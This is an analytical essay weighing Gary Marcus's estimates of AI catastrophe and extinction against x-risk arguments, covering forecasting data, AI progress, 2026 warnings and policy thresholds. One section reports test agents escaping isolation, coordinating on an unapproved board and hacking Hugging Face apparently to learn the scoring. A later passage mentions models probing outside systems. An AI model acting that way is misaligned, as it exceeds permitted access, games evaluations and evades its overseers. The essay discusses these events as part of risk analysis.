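The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced separate estimates for catastrophe and extinction, the same distinction that Marcus draws. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts on various dangers. From June to October they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, ten times Marcus's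 threshold, and extinction as any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| By 2100, median estimate | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The last column is a rough calculation, because the ratio of two medians may not match what any one person believed. Both groups agreed with Marcus that catastrophe was several times likelier than extinction, but their figures still imply that roughly one AI catastrophe in four or five would kill nearly everyone. That share would be smaller under Marcus's lower threshold, which includes more modest catastrophes.

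Months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters, who were less worried, later proved less accurate on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They had put the chance at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The error concerned AI's abilities rather than its danger, but a forecaster who expects slow progress will naturally expect less danger this century.

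A smaller study gives more direct evidence that timing matters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. After long discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. So the skeptics mostly thought the danger was far off.

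### How near is superintelligence?

Marcus has long expected AI to progress more slowly than AI companies expect. In a December 2024 reply quoted by Mind Matters, he listed causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning as weaknesses of language models and wrote that none had been "remotely robustly solved". When models got his old examples right, he suspected that the examples had entered their training data. Around the same time, Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at 10:1 odds on how many of ten difficult tasks AI would manage by the end of 2027. In February 2025, Marcus argued in Fortune that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", in the words of the article's headline. In April 2026, he argued there that AI would not take anyone's job soon, according to Futurism's summary.

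His view of mathematics now looks wrong. *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), an article in Live Science, describes how about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. The agents could not have copied the answer from their training data, because the problem was unsolved. AI has also begun to do some of the work of building better AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

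Marcus can fairly reply that an AI can make thousands of attempts at a proof and learn which ones work because a computer can check them. Nobody can check a plan to conquer the world this way, so the mathematical results are weak evidence about the physical and psychological reasoning on his list. He may also be right about pure scaling, since these systems rely on more than bigger models and more data. But that is less reassuring than it seems, because a superintelligence would be equally dangerous however it was built.

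Marcus conceded in September 2026 that superintelligence would eventually come, but he gave no year, so it is hard to say how much the 2026 results should change his p(doom). They should probably raise it, because two of his reasons for putting it no higher than 3% in July 2025, Grok's limits and the time left to prepare, are weaker now.

### Does an AI need malice?

In both his review and his interview with Big Think, Marcus relied on the absence of malice in existing systems. MIRI's argument doesn't require malice, only an AI with a goal that people get in the way of. This is the clearest case of the two sides failing to address each other's arguments, and the events of July 2026 are relevant to it.

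That month, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

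X-risk proponents can point out that the agents did serious, unauthorized things while pursuing a mundane goal, with no apparent wish to hurt anyone. They got around their isolation and cooperated in large numbers, which is close to what MIRI predicts an AI will do when it meets an obstacle. This makes it hard to argue that an AI without malice will stay within the limits its makers set.

Marcus's side can answer that the agents were trying to get a good score, did not try to take over anything larger and killed nobody. They were also taking a hacking test, so a tendency to break into things is less surprising than it would be in an AI that books flights. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan still rejects the case for doom after the year's incidents. The break-in also fits Marcus's theory well, because a company gave unreliable software more access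 than it could control. It is good evidence that AI can cause harm without malice, but weak evidence that the harm would extend to killing everyone.

Steven Pinker has long made a version of Marcus's point, arguing that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, challenged him to a debate, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker wrote about the subject again in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), whose subtitle separates "AI safety" from "AI doom", much as Marcus does. Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce ambition, but MIRI argues that the danger comes from persistence in a task, and companies are building persistent agents because customers will pay for them.

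### Survival without control

X-risk proponents also fear that AI will slip beyond human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes this among the paths it groups under "doom". An AI could take over governments, armies and industry, perhaps forever, without killing anyone, and this would not raise p(catastrophe) in Marcus's sense. Gorillas are in a similar position, since their survival depends on what people choose to do with their forests.

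MIRI doubts that such an arrangement would last. By some economists' reasoning, an AI would keep humans around to trade with, because even a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. If MIRI is right, losing control of AI would be an early stage of extinction, and dispersed survivors would eventually die too.

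There are reasons to doubt this too. "Forever" is a strong claim, and no human regime has proved permanent so far, although none has had rulers that never die and can copy themselves. An AI might also care about people a little, if training gave it a distorted version of human values rather than wholly alien ones, and that might be enough for it to leave them a small share of the Earth's resources. People could then live comfortably with no say in anything important. Whether that is a disaster depends on how much one values self-government.

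Marcus surely values it, since Musk's talk of a "biological bootloader" horrified him. But he seems never to have published a probability for permanent loss of control, and his 3% cannot be used as one.

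## Whether p(doom) is the right question for policy

In 2023, Marcus thought a rough p(doom) was worth having, even if people never agreed on the exact figure. Colleagues kept telling him that nobody knew how to estimate it. He replied that they were confusing how well people understand a risk with how big it is. He argued that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction", and that being unable to predict precisely whether synthetic biology will kill everyone is a poor reason to take no precautions. He added that people had also ridiculed early warnings about climate change and had been proved wrong.

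That argument answers people who would do nothing, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to give up, since it applies to any danger. Marcus partly avoided the problem by arguing that people should worry about p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption) whatever they thought of p(doom). If AI could soon help start a war, governments have a reason to act before anyone settles what a superintelligence would do.

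### When the number changes a decision

Marcus's explanation of the purpose of p(doom) estimates comes from Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland writing a dissertation on them. Englander told him in an email that p(doom) matters only "as it relates to specific decisions". People with a very low p(doom) may not want to restrict AI to prevent something so unlikely, though they may want to regulate it for other reasons. The higher people's estimates are, the more they will sacrifice to reduce the risk.

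Englander described a procedure in a comment on Marcus's essay. Analysts first work out the probabilities at which their decision would change, then collect plausible estimates from experts and models. If every plausible estimate falls within a range where they would make the same decision, such as 10% to 90%, they don't need a more precise number and can stop. Otherwise, they split the question into parts, ask the people who know most about each part, and continue for as long as the extra work seems worthwhile.

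A little algebra shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk of extinction, and that extinction would be a loss of L. The policy is worth its cost if

p(doom) × r × L > C

so the threshold is C / (r × L). The figures below are invented, with L set at 1,000.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Worth it at 3%? | Worth it at 30%? |
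|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses and audits | 1 | 10% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-year worldwide halt | 50 | 50% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Airstrikes on data centers, at the risk of war | 400 | 50% | 80% | No | No |

On these figures, someone who puts p(doom) at 3%, as Marcus did in July 2025, and someone who puts it at 30% should both want licenses and audits, so they don't need to settle the number to discuss those policies. Their disagreement does matter when they discuss a ten-year halt.

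The table leaves out catastrophes that people would survive. A policy that also prevents some of those is worth more, so its threshold is lower. Someone with a p(doom) near zero can therefore still favor strict rules. Two people with the same p(doom) can also want different policies because they disagree about how much people would lose from a halt or how bad extinction would be.

### The warnings of September 2026

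Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, quote him as saying both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that this was not a marketing stunt and that many executives spoke more mildly to the press.

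Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios also quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and said "most people could die" as a result. In Marcus's terms, that would be a catastrophe but not necessarily extinction.

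Marcus defended Coxon against critics who called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believed, and that Hubinger's post supported this account. It terrified Marcus that people with these beliefs had found reasons to carry on. He had made the same complaint in June 2023, in remarks to AFP carried by CGTN, when he asked why anyone who really saw an existential risk was "working on this at all".

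Marcus did not think that technical skill made Coxon or his colleagues experts on how the wider world works. It is reasonable to trust Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs without accepting those beliefs. Marcus's strongest objection is that 2030 is too soon, but this doesn't rebut Hubinger, whose ten-year window runs to 2036.

### Does talk of doom help AI companies?

In his essay of 10 September, Marcus argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had, on net, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, venture capitalists put in billions more. He called the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous. He also wrote that the safety work x-risk proponents had sponsored had not led to "a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem".

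Marcus's suspicion has some support. Anyone who warns that a product could defeat humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to go public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Other critics share the suspicion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

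However, warnings and investment could have grown together simply because AI was improving, which would both excite investors and frighten researchers. Marcus gave no evidence that distinguishes between these explanations. To show that the net effect of the warnings was to enrich the companies, he would need some idea of how much the companies would have raised if nobody had talked about extinction.

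Later events also count against him. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call without promising anything similar. Later in the month, Lau and colleagues report, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A company that used fear only as advertising would have little reason to hold back its newest product. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents their push as a consequence of the alarm.

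It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. AI companies disclosed that same month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites in OpenAI's case, and those incidents may have mattered more. The alarm also did not lead to a binding federal law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", signed a voluntary accord with the companies on 29 September.

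A slowdown run by the leading companies could also protect their lead, which would support Marcus's point about concentrated power. Four AI chatbot subscribers sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating. Hawley complained that AI executives were predicting the end of the world and wanted "an antitrust exemption as a reward".

The accusation is partly right, because fear of AI helped to create some of these companies. But Marcus has not shown that a decade of warnings did more to enrich them than to restrain them. The lack of a solution to alignment is weak evidence either way, because Marcus himself considers the problem very hard.

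Marcus listed the 2023 pause letter among the Doomers' publicity successes, but he had signed it himself, even though a colleague asked him whether it would create unjustified fears of imminent superintelligence. He wrote that same week that criticizing people for focusing on the "wrong risks" wasn't helping anybody, but by September 2026 he was making that criticism himself.

### Why x-risk proponents keep extinction central

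Many people concerned about existential risk think extinction deserves special attention even if it is much less likely than catastrophe. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for perhaps another billion years. If 1% of people survived, they could rebuild, and their descendants might vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far. Killing the last 1% would also prevent all those lives.

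Some philosophers reject this view because they hold that nobody is harmed by never being born. They think extinction would be bad mainly because of the deaths. They might also mourn the end of science, art and everything else that people had hoped to pass on, but they would not think extinction as bad as Parfit did.

The case for reducing extinction risk is also strong if we count only people alive today. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) discusses Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal and then turned to AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 times 8.3 billion people). He is unsure how worried to be. His calculation depends on the size of the reduction rather than on p(doom), but the reduction is no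 easier to estimate.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Marcus. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 83 million people, his minimum, by 0.1 points would save only 83,000 lives in expectation. Matching Gowers's figure would take a cut of ten points. At Marcus's own 3%, extinction accounts for about 249 million expected deaths, while a 30% chance of the smallest catastrophe accounts for about 25 million. Non-extinction catastrophes would have to kill 10% of humanity on average to equal the expected deaths from extinction. Catastrophe can therefore be ten times likelier than extinction and still account for fewer expected deaths. If p(doom) were one in 10,000, extinction would account for only 830,000 expected deaths, and catastrophe would matter far more. So p(doom) affects priorities even where it doesn't affect a particular rule.

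Marcus compared sepsis and cancer in reply to people who rank dangers. He added that nobody should drop seat-belt laws because car accidents kill fewer people than either, or ignore lead paint because there are guns. This is a good reply when two precautions don't compete for resources, as with seat-belt laws and cancer treatment. But senators and safety researchers have limited time, so they do have to rank dangers. Marcus's own complaint in 2026 was partly that extinction had received too much of the attention.

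### Numbers without a method

The most direct objection to all these calculations is that their probabilities are made up. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and centuries of records, and airlines have a hundred years of safety data. AI has never caused an extinction, so AI forecasters have no comparable data. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about AI more credible than anyone else's. She thinks combining many hunches, as forecasting tournaments do, doesn't help, because the average is as baseless as the individual hunches.

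Josh Marshall makes a similar complaint in Talking Points Memo and compares the habit to venture capital, where investors back ten wild plans in the hope that one succeeds. He still thinks it would be too easy to dismiss the warnings. Some forecasters admit the problem. Marcus admired Katja Grace, who arrived at 19% after a lengthy calculation and told her audience not to listen to the number very much because she might change it the next day.

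This objection is especially damaging to calculations like Gowers's. Nobody can detect a change of 0.1 points in the risk of extinction, so anyone can claim that a favorite project would produce one. If multiplying an unverifiable probability by an enormous loss could settle policy, whoever imagined the largest loss would always win. Parfit's argument worsens this problem because it implies an even larger loss.

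Shendruk's argument shows that Hubinger's 10% has a weak basis, but not that the risk is small. A government that ignores extinction is acting as if p(doom) were below every threshold for action, and it has no better data to support that. Englander's procedure is useful here because officials don't need to know whether the risk is 3% or 30% to adopt a rule that makes sense at both. Drastic measures are still hard to decide on, since serious people's estimates range from under 1% to over 90%, and the threshold for justifying a long halt probably lies somewhere in between.

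### Where the policies agree and where they part

In written answers to senators after the May 2023 hearing, Marcus (2023) asked for a national AI agency, a global one, and an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. He also wanted mandatory audits of systems already in use, licenses and watermarks so that courts could trace liability, and much more openness about training data. GeekWire reported that he was still arguing for FDA-style approval of risky new AI in a later talk in Seattle.

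A global agency would presumably need a treaty. In *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus recalls that Altman told him just before the hearing that he supported the idea of such an agency. Marcus urged him to tell the Senate and was amazed when he did.

Some investors prefer lawsuits by victims to regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but points out that aviation has both liability and regulation. When Hawley asked him in 2023 whether lawsuits might be enough, Marcus said that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. Liability is even weaker against catastrophe or extinction. Rules have to prevent these disasters in advance, because no company could pay for 83 million deaths and there would be nobody to sue after an extinction.

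People worried about existential risk want many of the same things as Marcus. Amodei, who shares some of their fears, proposed legislation in November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, which include risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Marcus could support all of these for his own reasons, because both sides would care if an auditor found that a model was easy to misuse or hard to control.

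Amodei's list also includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and here the two sides' concerns begin to differ. Marcus's 2023 proposals mostly deal with AI that companies release to the public. People who worry about existential risk also fear what a model might do inside a company before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a regulator that examined only products for sale might never have seen them. Marcus's argument about access also supports controls at that stage, since a model under test can have access to the internet.

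They differ more over stopping development. Marcus signed the letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Because such a long delay would be expensive and would postpone any good AI might do in medicine and science, it is much easier to justify if p(doom) is 30% than if it is 3%.

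The sharpest disagreement is over using force to restrict AI. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments should ban large training runs by international agreement and be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban. Englander conceded that someone with an extremely high p(doom) might start to consider such attacks. Marcus rejected them because he did not think the probabilities were high enough, or the danger imminent enough, to justify them "any time soon. (Or probably ever.)"
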